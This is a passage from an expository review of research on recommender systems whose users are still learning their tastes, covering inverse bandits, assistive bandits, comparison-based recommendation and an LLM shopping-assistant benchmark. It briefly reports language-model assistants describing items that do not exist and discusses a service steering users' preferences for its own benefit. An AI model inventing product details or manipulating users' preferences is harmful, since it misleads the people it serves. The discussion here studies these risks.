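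The translation fails when experience is uneven. If only about √t of Nora's first t records contain jazz, her unfamiliarity with jazz falls like t^(−1/4), and her errors about it correspond to ρ = 3/4 + γ. With γ = 0.2, ρ is 0.95 instead of 0.7. If she never picks jazz, her error about it need not shrink at all, so ρ = 1.

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues derive shrinking errors from a different kind of user, who learns the difference in utility between the two items in each pair. Nora would then learn about jazz even when she picked folk. For such a user, the total corruption stays at order T^ρ, up to logarithms, however unevenly the service chooses its pairs. The limit on each error still requires even exposure. Cheng and colleagues argue that gradient methods such as DBGD provide this by comparing items in random directions. The user in Yao and colleagues'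 model learns only from what she picks, so a guarantee for shrinking errors applies to her only if the service makes sure she hears enough of everything.

### Does this settle the question about learning users?

Cheng and colleagues write that their lower bound for linear utilities "happens to resolve an open problem" left by Yao and colleagues, because it shows that no algorithm can beat RAES's rate of T^(1/2+γ).

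The adversary in the proof doesn't have to behave like a learning user. It may make Nora wrong about an item she has heard a thousand times. But a learning user can also make the kind of error that the proof relies on. Suppose Nora judges every feature correctly except the amount of jazz. Its true weight is τ or −τ, but she believes it is zero. However much jazz she hears, the estimation rule allows her an error of order t^(γ−1/2). If τ = T^(γ−1/2), she can keep her false belief for all T rounds without breaking the rule, and her choices then never reveal whether she likes or dislikes jazz.

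The resulting loss depends on the shape of the catalogue. The proof uses a cube, in which the service can choose the amount of jazz independently of everything else. The best amount is at one extreme or the other, but the service cannot determine which, so it loses about τ per item. The total loss is of order T^(1/2+γ), as Cheng and colleagues say. For γ = 0.2 and T = 100,000, τ is 0.03 and the total loss is about 3,200 for each of the two items shown.

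RAES, however, needs a catalogue with a curved boundary, such as a ball, where more jazz means less of something else. If the service ignores a weight of τ = 0.03, its recommendation is off by only a small angle, and it loses about ½τ², or 0.0005, per item. The total loss is then of order T^(2γ), or about 50 in this example.

The rate T^(1/2+γ) can't be the best possible for curved catalogues, since RAES already achieves an exponent of 1/(2 − 2γ) with a shorter first phase. The lower bound therefore settles the question for cubes, but it remains open for the catalogues that Yao and colleagues had in mind. For those, the example of the stubborn user above shows that the best exponent is at least 2γ, so it lies between 2γ and 1/(2 − 2γ), or between 0.8 and 0.83 when γ = 0.4.

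## What an observer can infer from someone who is still learning

RCDB, RAES and RoSMID try to limit the effect of a user's errors by giving doubtful answers less weight, waiting until the user knows more, or learning more slowly. But the mistakes of someone who is learning also carry information about her taste. Suppose Nora browses freely among the genres on her music service. If she already knows that she likes jazz best and plays nothing else, an observer can tell that jazz is her favorite but not whether folk is a close second or a distant tenth. If she is still exploring, she keeps returning to genres that might be the best and soon abandons those that clearly aren't, so how often she returns to folk indicates roughly how much she likes it.

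Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring preferences from behaviour. Most of its methods assume that the person being observed has finished learning. But Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, point out that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether preferences could be determined "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

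### The inverse bandit problem

Guo and colleagues turn Russell's question into the *inverse bandit problem*. In each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K items and receives a random reward. An observer sees every pick but no rewards, and has to estimate the true utility of each item. Adding the same amount to all the utilities wouldn't change the learner's behaviour, so the observer must either know the value of the best item or estimate only the gaps between the items' utilities. The gaps are enough for a recommender, because regret depends only on them.

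Guo and colleagues first prove a limit that applies to every learner and every method of estimation. If the learner tries an item n times on average, there are cases in which the observer's average error about that item is at least

1/(16√n).

Even an observer who saw the rewards could only average n noisy measurements of the item, so an observer who sees less can't estimate it more accurately.

The observer can come close to this limit by using the moment at which the learner gives up on an item. Suppose Nora follows active arm elimination, with a margin of √(2 log T / n) around each average after n plays of each genre. She drops a genre once its average lies two margins below the best one. If the horizon T is 100,000 rounds, the true gap is 1 and her enjoyment varies with a standard deviation of 1, she drops folk after about 92 plays. The observer doesn't know her averages but can calculate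 that the margin is then 0.5. The averages differed by less than two margins just before the drop and by more just after it, so they must have differed by about 1. If she had dropped folk after 41 plays, the estimate would be 1.5, and after 368 plays it would be 0.5.

A learner who follows an upper-confidence-bound rule always picks the item with the highest sum of average and margin. She never drops folk for good, but when she last plays it before going back to jazz, the two sums are almost equal, so the gap between the averages is about the difference between the margins. With the same numbers, this happens at around her 22nd folk record, when the margin is about 1.02 for folk and 0.02 for jazz.

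In both cases, the observer recovers the gap between Nora's own averages at the moment she switches. This gap is close to the true one only because she has heard enough by then for her averages to be roughly right. Guo and colleagues prove that her sampling error accounts for nearly all of the observer's error. Their estimators therefore match the lower limit up to a constant and a logarithmic factor.

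Counting how often she played each genre would rank the genres correctly. But the gap determines the count only up to a constant that can differ between genres, so an estimate of the gap based on the count may not become more accurate over time.

### Good learners leave little evidence

A good learner wastes few rounds on poor items, and the observer has correspondingly little to go on. Under the upper-confidence-bound rule, Nora plays folk about 2 log T / gap² times. The observer's typical error is then

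gap / √(2 log T),

which is about a fifth of the gap at T = 100,000. To halve it, log T must quadruple, so T has to rise to 10^20. The absolute error is largest for the genres she likes least, where it does least harm to recommendations.

Guo and colleagues also study learners who explore more than they need to. These learners use wider margins, and their regret is of order T^ν for some ν between 0 and 1. The table compares such a learner with an ordinary one when the gap is 1. Each folk record Nora plays then adds 1 to her regret, so her total regret equals the number of folk records she plays.

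| Rounds T | Folk plays, ordinary learner | Observer's typical error | Folk plays, ν = 0.25 | Observer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 0.30 | 26 | 0.20 |
| 100,000 | 22 | 0.21 | 125 | 0.09 |
| 10 million | 32 | 0.18 | 436 | 0.05 |
| 10 billion | 46 | 0.15 | 2,519 | 0.02 |

At 100,000 rounds, the more exploratory Nora gives up almost six times as much enjoyment as the less exploratory one, and the observer's error falls by a little more than half. In Guo and colleagues' simulations with two items, the squared error was inversely proportional to the learner's regret, as the theory predicts. With four items, the estimates were worst for the items furthest from the best.

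The observer can infer more when items share features, because each record Nora plays is then also evidence about similar records. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner who eliminates items in phases of increasing length. Items eliminated in the last phase must be almost as good as the best one, and the observer can use the elimination rule to work out how close they are. The observer picks a few of these items whose feature vectors point in different directions and fits the preference weights to them. The error then falls as a power of T instead of as 1/√(log T). In the most favourable catalogues, which are dense and smooth around the best item, the rate approaches 1/√T.

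Guha and colleagues tried this with weights derived from real MovieLens film ratings and Amazon music ratings. With two to eight features, the observer's error was between 29% and 50% of the length of the true weight vector for films, and between 13% and 43% for music. For films with two features, the learner's own error was only 0.4%, far smaller than the observer's. With eight features, the learner's error was also large, at 46%. The ratings supplied only the features and tastes, and the elimination algorithm made all the choices. The observer also received a list of the items not yet eliminated in each phase, which no listening log contains.

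### Recovering beliefs instead

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) have the observer try instead to recover what the learner currently believes, which for Nora means the gaps between her perceived utilities. They argue that, without further information, the observer can't learn anything else about her rewards from her choices.

Their learner chooses at random, with probabilities that depend on her beliefs. In the reference version,

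P(Nora picks a) = F((perceived(a) − L) / sd(a)).

Here perceived(a) is her perceived utility of item a, sd(a) measures how unsure she is of that utility, and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution. The level L is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rule approximates *Thompson sampling*, a standard method in which a learner picks each item with a probability equal to the probability she assigns to its being the best.

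The observer applies the formula in reverse, a method that Petriconi and colleagues call iLITE. In their model, Nora's uncertainty depends on how many records she has heard and not on how much she enjoyed them, so the observer can calculate sd(a) from the log. The unknown L cancels out of the difference between two items:

perceived(b) − perceived(a) = sd(b)·F⁻¹(P(b)) − sd(a)·F⁻¹(P(a)).

Nora has heard two jazz records that averaged 1.5 and ten folk records that averaged 2. If she had no strong opinions beforehand, her uncertainty is 0.71 for jazz and 0.32 for folk, the same figures as for unfamiliarity in the model behind RAES. With the normal curve, she picks jazz 31% of the time, and the observer calculates from this that she rates folk 0.5 above jazz. That matches what she believes, although in truth she would prefer jazz by 1.

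### Why the inversion becomes unstable

The curve F is flat at both ends, so a small error in an extreme probability produces a large error in the inferred belief. If the observer misjudges Nora's 31% by one percentage point, the recovered gap changes by 0.03. If she picks jazz only 2% of the time and her uncertainty about both genres is unchanged, the same mistake changes the gap by 0.18 to 0.28. If her true chance of picking jazz is 1%, more than a third of samples of 100 choices will contain no jazz, and the formula will return an infinite gap. Once a learner has settled on a favourite, very different opinions of the remaining items lead to nearly the same behaviour.

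Petriconi and colleagues use only rounds where the learner picks an item other than her most-played one and both items meet a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes the inversion more stable but leaves fewer rounds. They measure success by dividing the total error in the usable rounds by the number of all rounds. This figure falls as the learner settles, even if the estimates don't improve, so they warn against treating the drop as a sign of better inversion.

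The observer also has to estimate the probabilities, and a single choice gives little information about them. If Nora kept the same beliefs for 100 choices, the recovered gap of 0.5 would have a 95% margin of error of about 0.27. But in those 100 choices she would hear about 31 more jazz records, and her beliefs would change. The guarantee for estimates made from choices alone avoids this problem by assuming that the learner updates her beliefs only between batches. The simulations use batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, so at fifty choices a day, Nora's beliefs would have to stay the same for ten to forty days. Petriconi and colleagues also tried a moving window over the last 20 to 100 choices, which suits real listeners better, but they give no guarantee for it.

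The same trade-off arises in more complex tasks. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, inferred rewards by observing a simulated agent as it learned to cross a seven-by-seven grid. They treated each bundle of 15 consecutive attempts as the product of a single policy and inferred the rewards from how the policy changed between bundles. Larger bundles contain more data, but the agent changes more within each one. An agent trained on the inferred rewards earned 57.8 on average, compared with 57.5 for one trained on the true rewards. The first 750 of 5,000 attempts were enough to infer the rough shape of the rewards. The method assumes that the agent learns by small gradient steps of a known size, which is reasonable for some software but not for a listener.

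### What the simulations of iLITE show

In their main tests, Petriconi and colleagues use four items with true utilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and simulate 100 learners per setting. iLITE recovers the learners' beliefs perfectly when it has exact probabilities and the right rule. When the probabilities are estimated from batches, larger batches give more accurate estimates.

Among learners that follow other rules, iLITE did best with Thompson sampling and worst with Maillard sampling. The errors levelled off at a moderate size, but the conditions were favourable because the observer knew the exact probabilities and the analysis left out runs in which the learner's rule differed too much from the reference. The minimum probability was 0.4, so iLITE worked only in rounds when two items together accounted for at least 80% of the learner's choices. With eight items, hardly any rounds met this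 condition.

iLITE also needs to know how uncertain the learner was at the start. When Petriconi and colleagues gave it a starting variance for one item that was up to four times too large or too small, the errors were greatest early on and generally shrank as the learner gained experience. The early rounds are also the ones with the most exploration, so the method is most sensitive to this assumption when it has the most to work with.

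### Nobody knows how Nora learns

The strongest objection to all these methods is that real users don't tell the observer how they learn. Suppose Nora tries two jazz records, underrates the genre and plays only folk for the rest of 100,000 rounds. An observer who believes she follows the upper-confidence-bound rule will conclude that she had good reason to avoid jazz, and will estimate her utility for it at about 3.4 below her utility for folk. Nora's own estimate would be 0.5 below, and her true utility for jazz is 1 higher than for folk.

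Assuming only that she learns well isn't enough either. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who picks at random for about T^(2/3) rounds and then stays with the item that has done best. Her regret is sublinear, but an observer can learn only her final favourite from the log, because her random picks don't depend on her rewards. Guo and colleagues' estimators require the observer to know the exact rule. If the observer knows the rule but not the width of the margins, the estimated gaps are correct up to a common factor, so the observer can still tell that one genre falls twice as far short of the best as another. The paper leaves open how to learn from learners who choose at random, as people often do.

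Petriconi and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their guarantee covers any learner whose choice probabilities and beliefs stay close to those of the reference rule, and the permitted error grows with the distance from that rule. If Nora used Thompson sampling with the same beliefs as before, she would pick jazz 26% of the time instead of 31%, and the observer would infer a gap of 0.66 instead of 0.5, which is a tolerable error. But no one has shown that real listeners stay this close to the reference rule, and the observer can't check it from the choices alone because the beliefs are hidden.

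Other researchers assume less about how people learn, but they rely on knowing more about the options people didn't choose. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, infer how much advertisers value a click, assuming only that their bidding has low regret. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends this approach to agents with many unknown values. In an auction, the platform can work out what a different bid would have won and cost, so it can use the low-regret assumption to narrow down how much the bidder values a click. A music service has no record of how much a listener would have enjoyed the albums she didn't play.

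Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, reconstruct how doctors' priorities in allocating livers for transplant changed over time. One of their two algorithms assumes that decision-makers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the other assumes only that their behaviour changes smoothly. Guha and colleagues note that these methods work well in experiments but have no proof that their estimates converge to the truth.

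### The case for ignoring the early choices

Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, take the opposite view of early mistakes and discard them. In their setting, the learner chooses in each round from a new selection of items with known features. The observer ignores the initial rounds and looks for the preference weights that best reproduce the remaining choices. The learner may follow any rule, as long as her chance of picking the wrong item after those initial rounds stays below some limit η < 1/2 for every selection.

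With N rounds, the observer's loss per recommendation is then of order 1/√N, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2η). This factor is 1.25 if her error rate η is 10%, and 10 if it is 45%. In simulations with 50 features and 200 items, the observer's error was high when it kept every round or discarded nearly all of them, and lowest in between. Kong and colleagues recommend discarding N^0.9 rounds, or about 4,000 out of 10,000.

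This result doesn't contradict that of Guo and colleagues, because the late choices contain different information in the two settings. If Nora can always choose jazz, her late choices are all jazz, and an observer can't learn from them what she thinks of folk. If the selection changes every evening and jazz is sometimes missing, even a fully experienced Nora reveals whether she prefers folk to opera. Kong and colleagues also aim only for good decisions. They accept that many different weights could explain the same choices, and they don't try to measure how much she prefers one item to another.

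Their assumption fails for the Nora who has given up on jazz, because she picks the wrong item whenever both genres are on offer. Kong and colleagues suggest checking whether choices become more predictable over time, as they did in the simulations. Nora's choices would still pass this test, because always playing folk is perfectly predictable.

### Which target should a recommender want?

Hüyük and colleagues distinguish what a decision-maker appears to be optimising from what she ought to be optimising. A music service needs to know Nora's beliefs to predict whether she will accept a jazz record tonight, but it needs to know her true utilities to keep regret low.

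The service can infer her beliefs from her choices, and the log also shows how many records she has heard. If each belief is a plain average of what she has heard, the service can treat it as a measurement of true utility with a known margin of error. After two jazz records and ten folk records, the standard error of the difference is √(1/2 + 1/10) = 0.77. Her inferred belief that folk is better by 0.5 is therefore compatible with anything from a lead of 2.0 for folk to a lead of 1.0 for jazz, a range that just includes the true difference. After 100 records of each genre, the standard error is only 0.14, and the distinction between belief and true utility hardly matters.

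The calculation is too optimistic for two reasons. People tend to abandon a genre after a run of bad luck, so their averages for abandoned genres are more often too low than too high. And if Nora forgets as quickly as the participants in Zhang and Yu's experiment seemed to, her hundredth record adds little to her knowledge, so she knows less than the number of records would suggest.

Recovered beliefs can also expose preferences that a user never meant to disclose, a privacy question that Petriconi and colleagues leave open. But even with a perfect record of Nora's beliefs, the service couldn't know how she would feel about jazz after a year of listening. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) describes the same limit in games, where passively observing the players is often not enough to determine what they want. It lets the observer pay them to act differently.

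## Systems that help users find out what they like

A music service can change what Nora does more cheaply by playing her some jazz than by paying her. RAES already includes rounds whose only purpose is to give her experience. Some researchers go further and argue that a system should help users learn their own tastes as well as allow for their errors, because users who know their tastes better give better feedback and make better choices.

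### The assistive bandit

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) places a robot between a person and a bandit problem with N options. Each round has three steps.

1. The human suggests an option, based on what the pair have tried so far and how rewarding she found it.
2. The robot sees the suggestion and picks an option, which may be a different one.
3. The human sees what the robot picked and receives the reward, which the robot never sees.

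Regret depends only on the robot's picks, so a bad suggestion adds no regret unless the robot follows it. Nora might ask her service for folk and hear jazz instead. The robot can always follow every suggestion and do as well as she would alone. Chan and colleagues ask when it can do better.

It can easily do better if Nora is noisily optimal, meaning that she knows her taste and makes only independent random mistakes. The robot simply picks whatever she has suggested most often. Its expected regret, over any number of rounds, is at most

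Σ gap / (√p_best − √p)², summed over the options that are not the best,

where p is the probability that she suggests the option in question and p_best the probability that she suggests the best one. If she asks for jazz 73% of the time and folk 27%, and the gap is 1, the limit is about 9. In an ordinary bandit problem, regret has to grow at least like log T, so a person who knows what she wants is easier to assist than the problem is to solve from scratch.

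### Why the same robot fails a learner

Suppose instead that Nora is a *greedy* learner, who always suggests the genre with the higher average so far. She knows that folk is worth 2 to her but has never heard jazz, so she suggests jazz first. Her enjoyment of jazz records averages 3 with a standard deviation of 1, so the first record has a 16% chance of scoring below 2. If it does, she suggests folk next. Each genre now has one suggestion, and a robot that breaks ties in favour of the latest suggestion plays folk.

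Nora is now in the vicious circle that RAES was built to break. Each further request for folk shifts the robot's count further towards it, so neither she nor the robot will ever go back, and the expected regret is at least 0.16 per round for as long as she subscribes. A different way of breaking ties would make this outcome rarer but still possible. Chan and colleagues use this argument to prove that a robot that copies the most frequent suggestion can fail permanently with a greedy learner.

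A robot can help a user learn what she likes by making her try every option. Chan and colleagues consider a *noisily greedy* human, who suggests the option with the highest average reward so far more often than any other. They prove that for every such human, some robot achieves sublinear regret. This robot reserves infinitely many rounds for each option in advance, though the reserved rounds make up a shrinking share of the total. In all other rounds, it picks the option she has suggested most often. The reserved rounds bring her average for each option close to its true value, and counting her suggestions removes the effect of her mistakes.

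For example, the service could reserve rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, alternating between jazz and folk. Suppose Nora has heard two jazz records that averaged 1.5, and she rates folk at 2. If the jazz records in rounds 1 and 9 are of typical quality, her average for jazz rises to 2.25. She asks for jazz from round 10, and by round 19 she has requested it more often than folk. The service has corrected her opinion without knowing which genre was better or seeing any of her rewards. Over 100,000 rounds, the schedule also forces about 158 folk records on her, each with an average reward 1 lower than jazz.

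### A poor learner who is easy to help

Better learners do not always make better partners for the robot. Chan and colleagues found this with *win-stay-lose-shift*, a simple strategy for problems in which each reward is either 1 or 0. The human suggests the last option again if its reward was 1 and otherwise switches to another at random.

Suppose Nora likes 80% of jazz records and 60% of folk records. If she follows this strategy on her own, a third of what she plays will always be folk, and over 100,000 records she will miss about 6,700 that she would have liked. But a robot that hears her suggestions can tell whether she liked each record. After it plays jazz, she asks for jazz again if she liked the record and for something else if she didn't. The robot can therefore run any standard bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself. With the best of these algorithms, the number of missed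 records grows like 1.9·log T, where T is the number of records played, which is about 22 for 100,000 records.

Together, the human and the system can match the optimum for the ordinary bandit problem, although the human alone has regret that grows in proportion to T, the number of rounds. A greedy learner's suggestion reveals only which option has the highest average reward in her experience so far.

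Chan and colleagues also derive a limit from information theory that applies to every human and robot. If the robot's chance of picking a wrong option in some round is at most ε, the suggestions up to then must contain at least

(1 − ε)·log₂N − 1

bits of information about which option is best. With 16 genres and an error rate of 5%, that is 2.8 of the 4 bits it takes to name one genre. With two genres the formula gives zero or less and sets no limit. Her suggestions can't contain more information about the best option than her experience does, so the robot must also make sure that she tries enough of the options.

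### The simulations

To test these results, Chan and colleagues trained neural networks to act as the robot in games of 50 rounds with four options. Each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random at the start of the game. Five kinds of simulated learner played the human. The table shows how many more rewards per game each kind of learner got with the robot than alone.

| Learner | Robot trained for this learner | Robot trained for the greedy learner | Robot trained for a noisily optimal human |
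|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

With the right robot, win-stay-lose-shift had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided learner. The Gittins learner had almost nothing to gain, and Chan and colleagues attribute its small loss to imperfect training of the robot.

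The last column shows the results when the robot assumes that a learner already knows her taste. Four of the five learners would have done better without the robot. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was usually less harmful, with better results than the assumption of noisy optimality in 16 of the 20 possible mismatches. The robot trained for the greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners. But the greedy learner benefited only from that robot, and the robot trained for the Gittins learner harmed every learner except the upper-credible-limit one.

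Across variants of these strategies, the pair's regret tended to be lower when the learner's first five suggestions revealed more about the best option (correlation −0.82). Learners who chose more randomly were harder to help.

In another version, the robot moves first and either picks an option or lets the human pick. It learns something from her only when it gives up control. The trained robot developed a pattern that nobody had programmed:

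- *Explore.* It picks all the options about equally often, so that the human gets to know them.
- *Observe.* It lets her choose, to find out which one she now prefers.
- *Exploit.* It picks that option for the rest of the game.

A robot trained with humans who already knew the rewards skipped the first phase. Win-stay-lose-shift was less useful here, because every choice that informed the robot was also carried out.

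The experiments used short programs in place of human users, so they did not show how people react when a system overrules their choices. A subscriber who asks for folk and gets jazz may cancel. The model also leaves out circumstances that change what an option is worth to her, such as whether she is working or at a party.

*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) tests the same arrangement with a biased simulated human, who gives losses more weight than gains and misjudges probabilities. The robot sees the category of each outcome but not its value, and it knows the exact form of the bias. It infers the values that would explain her choices, corrects for the bias and chooses accordingly. When the risky option was better, the robot raised the average return over 300 rounds from 82.0 to 84.1, a difference that was not statistically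 significant (p = 0.058). An unbiased learner's return was 100.4. When the safe option was better, her caution had been helping her, and the robot lowered her return from 161.4 to 159.2.

### Comparing records after hearing them

In the assistive bandit, Nora suggests what to play next, so her suggestions mix experience with guesswork. ROAM, an algorithm by Sankagiri and colleagues, asks her to compare records only after she has heard them, setting each new one against an earlier one. Sankagiri and colleagues prefer comparisons to star ratings because a rating depends on the user's mood that day, and because star ratings can't distinguish between two records that both deserve five stars.

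The service recommends one item from a new selection each round, but takes the comparison item y from Nora's history, at no extra regret.

A narrow history limits what the service can learn from comparisons. If Nora has heard only jazz, comparing tonight's jazz record with last week's won't show what she thinks of folk. Sankagiri and colleagues therefore require a *rich* history. For any new item, and anything the service is unsure about, a rich history contains a past item that differs from the new one in a way that makes the comparison informative. They prove that ROAM's opening phase of random recommendations almost certainly produces such a history, which then stays rich because no item ever leaves it.

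The regret bound follows in three steps.

1. Since ROAM recommends the item with the highest estimated utility, its loss is at most its error about the difference between that item and the best one on offer.
2. Because the history is rich, the uncertainty about this difference is at most a fixed multiple of the uncertainty about the comparison that ROAM is about to make.
3. Every answer reduces the uncertainty of later comparisons, so over T rounds the uncertainties add up to only about √(dT).

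The error in step 1 also contains a factor of about √d/κ, where κ is again the smallest slope of the link function. For items no further than 1 from the origin, the total regret is of order

d√T / (κ√v),

apart from logarithmic factors. Here v measures how varied the items are: it is the average squared difference between two random items, taken in the direction where they differ least. The factor 1/√v is the price of taking y from the history instead of the current selection. If the items are spread evenly over a ball, it adds another √d.

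In the simulations, ROAM's regret was far below this bound. The simulations used five features, 1,000 new items per round and 1,000 rounds, of which the first 50 were random. With these numbers, the constants in the proof put the bound above 800,000, although the regret can't exceed 2,000. Regret was high without the random phase, but 25 random rounds were better than 50, 75 or 100.

CoLSTIM, the rival algorithm in these simulations, has to use the second of its two new items both to learn the user's taste and to please her. With little exploration it learned slowly, and with a lot it learned quickly but recommended too many poor items. ROAM had lower regret than all four versions of CoLSTIM that Sankagiri and colleagues tried, and its only exploration setting is the length of the random phase.

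The model ignores the burden of answering questions, which would justify asking one after every record. Sankagiri and colleagues call this impractical and suggest adding that burden to the regret. They would also like to compare each record with recent ones, which Nora remembers better. But once the service knows her taste, her recent records are all similar and no longer form a rich history.

### Shoppers who can't yet say what they want

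Both approaches assume that the user learns by consuming items. Someone buying hiking boots usually buys one pair, and she may not know that boots come in different widths or that the depth of the tread limits where she can walk. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that shopping assistants based on language models should teach such a customer enough to say what she wants. Most assistants only ask her questions, which assumes she already knows what she wants.

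Their model of the user, CoPref, starts from a target item that would suit her. Her preference on each feature is the target's value for that feature, but she is aware of only a few of these preferences at first. The model sorts features into three types, which it takes from the economics of consumer information:

- *Search features*, such as size, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need examples. She can't describe the neckline she wants but recognises it when she sees it.
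- *Credence features* need an explanation. She can't choose between viscose and lyocell until someone tells her how the fabrics differ.

The type depends on the person as well as the feature. In a small study, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation at least once, and gender was the only feature that all of them treated alike. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation.

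CoShop is a benchmark built on this model. It has catalogues of clothes, films and books, each with about 27,000 to 39,000 items. For each catalogue, Saracay and colleagues built 100 simulated users from real purchase or rating histories. The target is the user's last purchase, or the last item she rated at least four stars out of five. Each session has four stages.

1. The assistant talks to the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue, ask up to 20 questions and show up to ten items.
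2. It searches the catalogue more thoroughly, looking at up to 250 items.
3. It writes a report that recommends five items.
4. The user picks one, based only on the report and the preferences she has become aware of.

The session succeeds only if she picks the target, so the assistant can fail by leaving the target out of the report or by including it when she has learned too little to recognise it. Saracay and colleagues call the success rate *team accuracy*, and the table gives it for the five language models they tested.

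| Model | Clothes, all preferences given at the start | Clothes, user can answer any question | Clothes, CoPref user | Films, CoPref user | Books, CoPref user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 84% | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86% | 68% | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 70% | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 55% | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 45% | 26% | 23% | 8% |

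No model exceeded 56%. With clothes, all five could find the target when given all the preferences, so the low scores must come from the conversation. The evidence is weaker for films and books. Even with all the preferences, GPT-5.2 found the right film only 31% of the time, and two smaller models often failed for technical reasons. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored above 90% on all three catalogues with full information, and its average fell from 94% to 28% with CoPref users.

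### What went wrong in the conversations

At the end of the conversation, the simulated users were aware of at most 54% of their preferences on average. The assistants were told that some preferences need examples or explanations, but all five models relied on questions and examples. The median number of explanations was zero, although the models did explain a feature when the user asked.

About 20% of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm something they had already said, and in 37% of conversations it stopped after two turns. In one longer session, the user wanted a simple A-line dress without pockets. GPT-5.2 used all 20 of its questions before it searched the catalogue, and it checked several times that she wanted no pockets. When it asked about her budget, she had no idea. Then it showed her six dresses with detailed descriptions, and she realised that she wanted a collar, a gathered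 waist, no stretch and a price under $40, which led the next search to the target dress.

Other models gave less useful examples. In 47% of its conversations, Claude Haiku 4.5 described items that didn't exist. In 35% of GPT-4.1 mini's conversations, the user asked for more detail about a promising item and was told only what she already knew.

Most of the harm from the incomplete preferences came before the user made her choice. With clothes, GPT-5.2 left the target out of its five recommendations in 35% of sessions, and in another 9% it included the target but the user picked something else. Saracay and colleagues then replayed the final choice with complete descriptions and a fully informed user. For every model, this user picked the target more often than the assistant had ranked it first.

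When Saracay and colleagues replaced the example descriptions that GPT-4.1 mini wrote during the conversation with full catalogue entries, users became aware of 61% of their preferences instead of 44%, and average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%. Accuracy was lower when the system had access to the user's past purchases or ratings, both for the two models tested and in all three catalogues.

Some of the failures may come from the benchmark itself. The simulated user uses another language model to identify which feature a question is about. Its choices matched human judgments in 74% of cases, and its errors often made the user answer "I don't know" to a good question. The benchmark also infers each feature's type from the user's history, with odd results. It treats the author's name as a credence feature for all 100 readers, so the assistant has to mention the right author in a paragraph of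 explanation before the reader can ask for that author's books. In other ways, CoPref users are unusually easy to teach, because they need only one example or explanation and never forget or change their minds.

### Teaching or steering?

A service that chooses what Nora hears and explains genres to her could also push her towards whatever suits the service. Research on assistance rarely addresses this risk. Chan and colleagues say the robot should help by "modeling and influencing" how people learn, but they don't discuss manipulation. Their model leaves little room for it because Nora's true utilities are fixed, she judges every record by her own enjoyment, and the robot's only aim is to increase that enjoyment. The guarantee for noisily greedy humans also requires the robot to give every option a turn, so a service that reserved rounds only for the record labels that paid it would lose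 the guarantee.

Koller and colleagues' robot comes closer to overruling the user, because it treats her caution as an error and removes it from her choices. If Nora really prefers a reliably pleasant evening to a gamble on a brilliant one, her caution is part of her taste, and correcting it makes her worse off by her own standards.

Saracay and colleagues build in several safeguards. They fix the target before the conversation starts, so the assistant can't talk the user into a different taste. An explanation counts only if it covers the value the user would want. They instruct the assistant to write the final report as an "impartial, comprehensive, and honest advisor", and a report that favours the wrong item can lower the score.

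Because the target is fixed, however, the benchmark can't detect an assistant that would steer real people. Saracay and colleagues start from the view, taken from earlier research, that people form their preferences during the interaction, but their simulated users only uncover preferences that already exist. In one session, Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared four fabrics and recommended cotton or a stretch fabric. The simulated user then asked for cotton because the target was made of cotton. A real shopper might have asked for it because of the recommendation. The sweater study doesn't separate the two possibilities either, since it counted any preference that people wrote down after an explanation as a success.

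One way to tell them apart would be to ask shoppers again after the purchase, as ROAM does. If they preferred the sweaters they chose after an explanation to the ones they had chosen without help, that would be evidence of teaching. The test would be imperfect because earlier experiences can anchor later judgements, as Sankagiri and colleagues point out, and the assistant's advice would be one of those experiences.

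## How recommendations slow or distort what users learn

A recommender's suggestions determine what a user hears and therefore what she learns, though most recommenders aren't designed to teach. If a service plays Nora mostly jazz, her errors about folk shrink more slowly than if it alternates between the two, so her imperfection rate ρ depends partly on what the service plays. An algorithm such as RoSMID takes this rate as given, even though its own recommendations help determine it.

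Recommendations also affect choices directly. A user who trusts the service may follow its suggestion even if she thinks another option is better, and her choice then reveals little about her.

### When drivers stop disagreeing with the app

Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, analyse this problem with the example of a navigation app. Local drivers arrive one after another, and each chooses between two routes, A and B. The advantage of A over B is

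x·θ + z.

Here x describes the trip and is available to both the driver and the app. The number θ describes the local roads, including hazards that no map shows, and only the drivers know it. Only the app has data on current congestion, z. The app recommends one route and records which one the driver takes, but gets no data on how the journey went. It starts with the interval from −1 to 1 for θ and narrows it when a driver's choice rules out some values.

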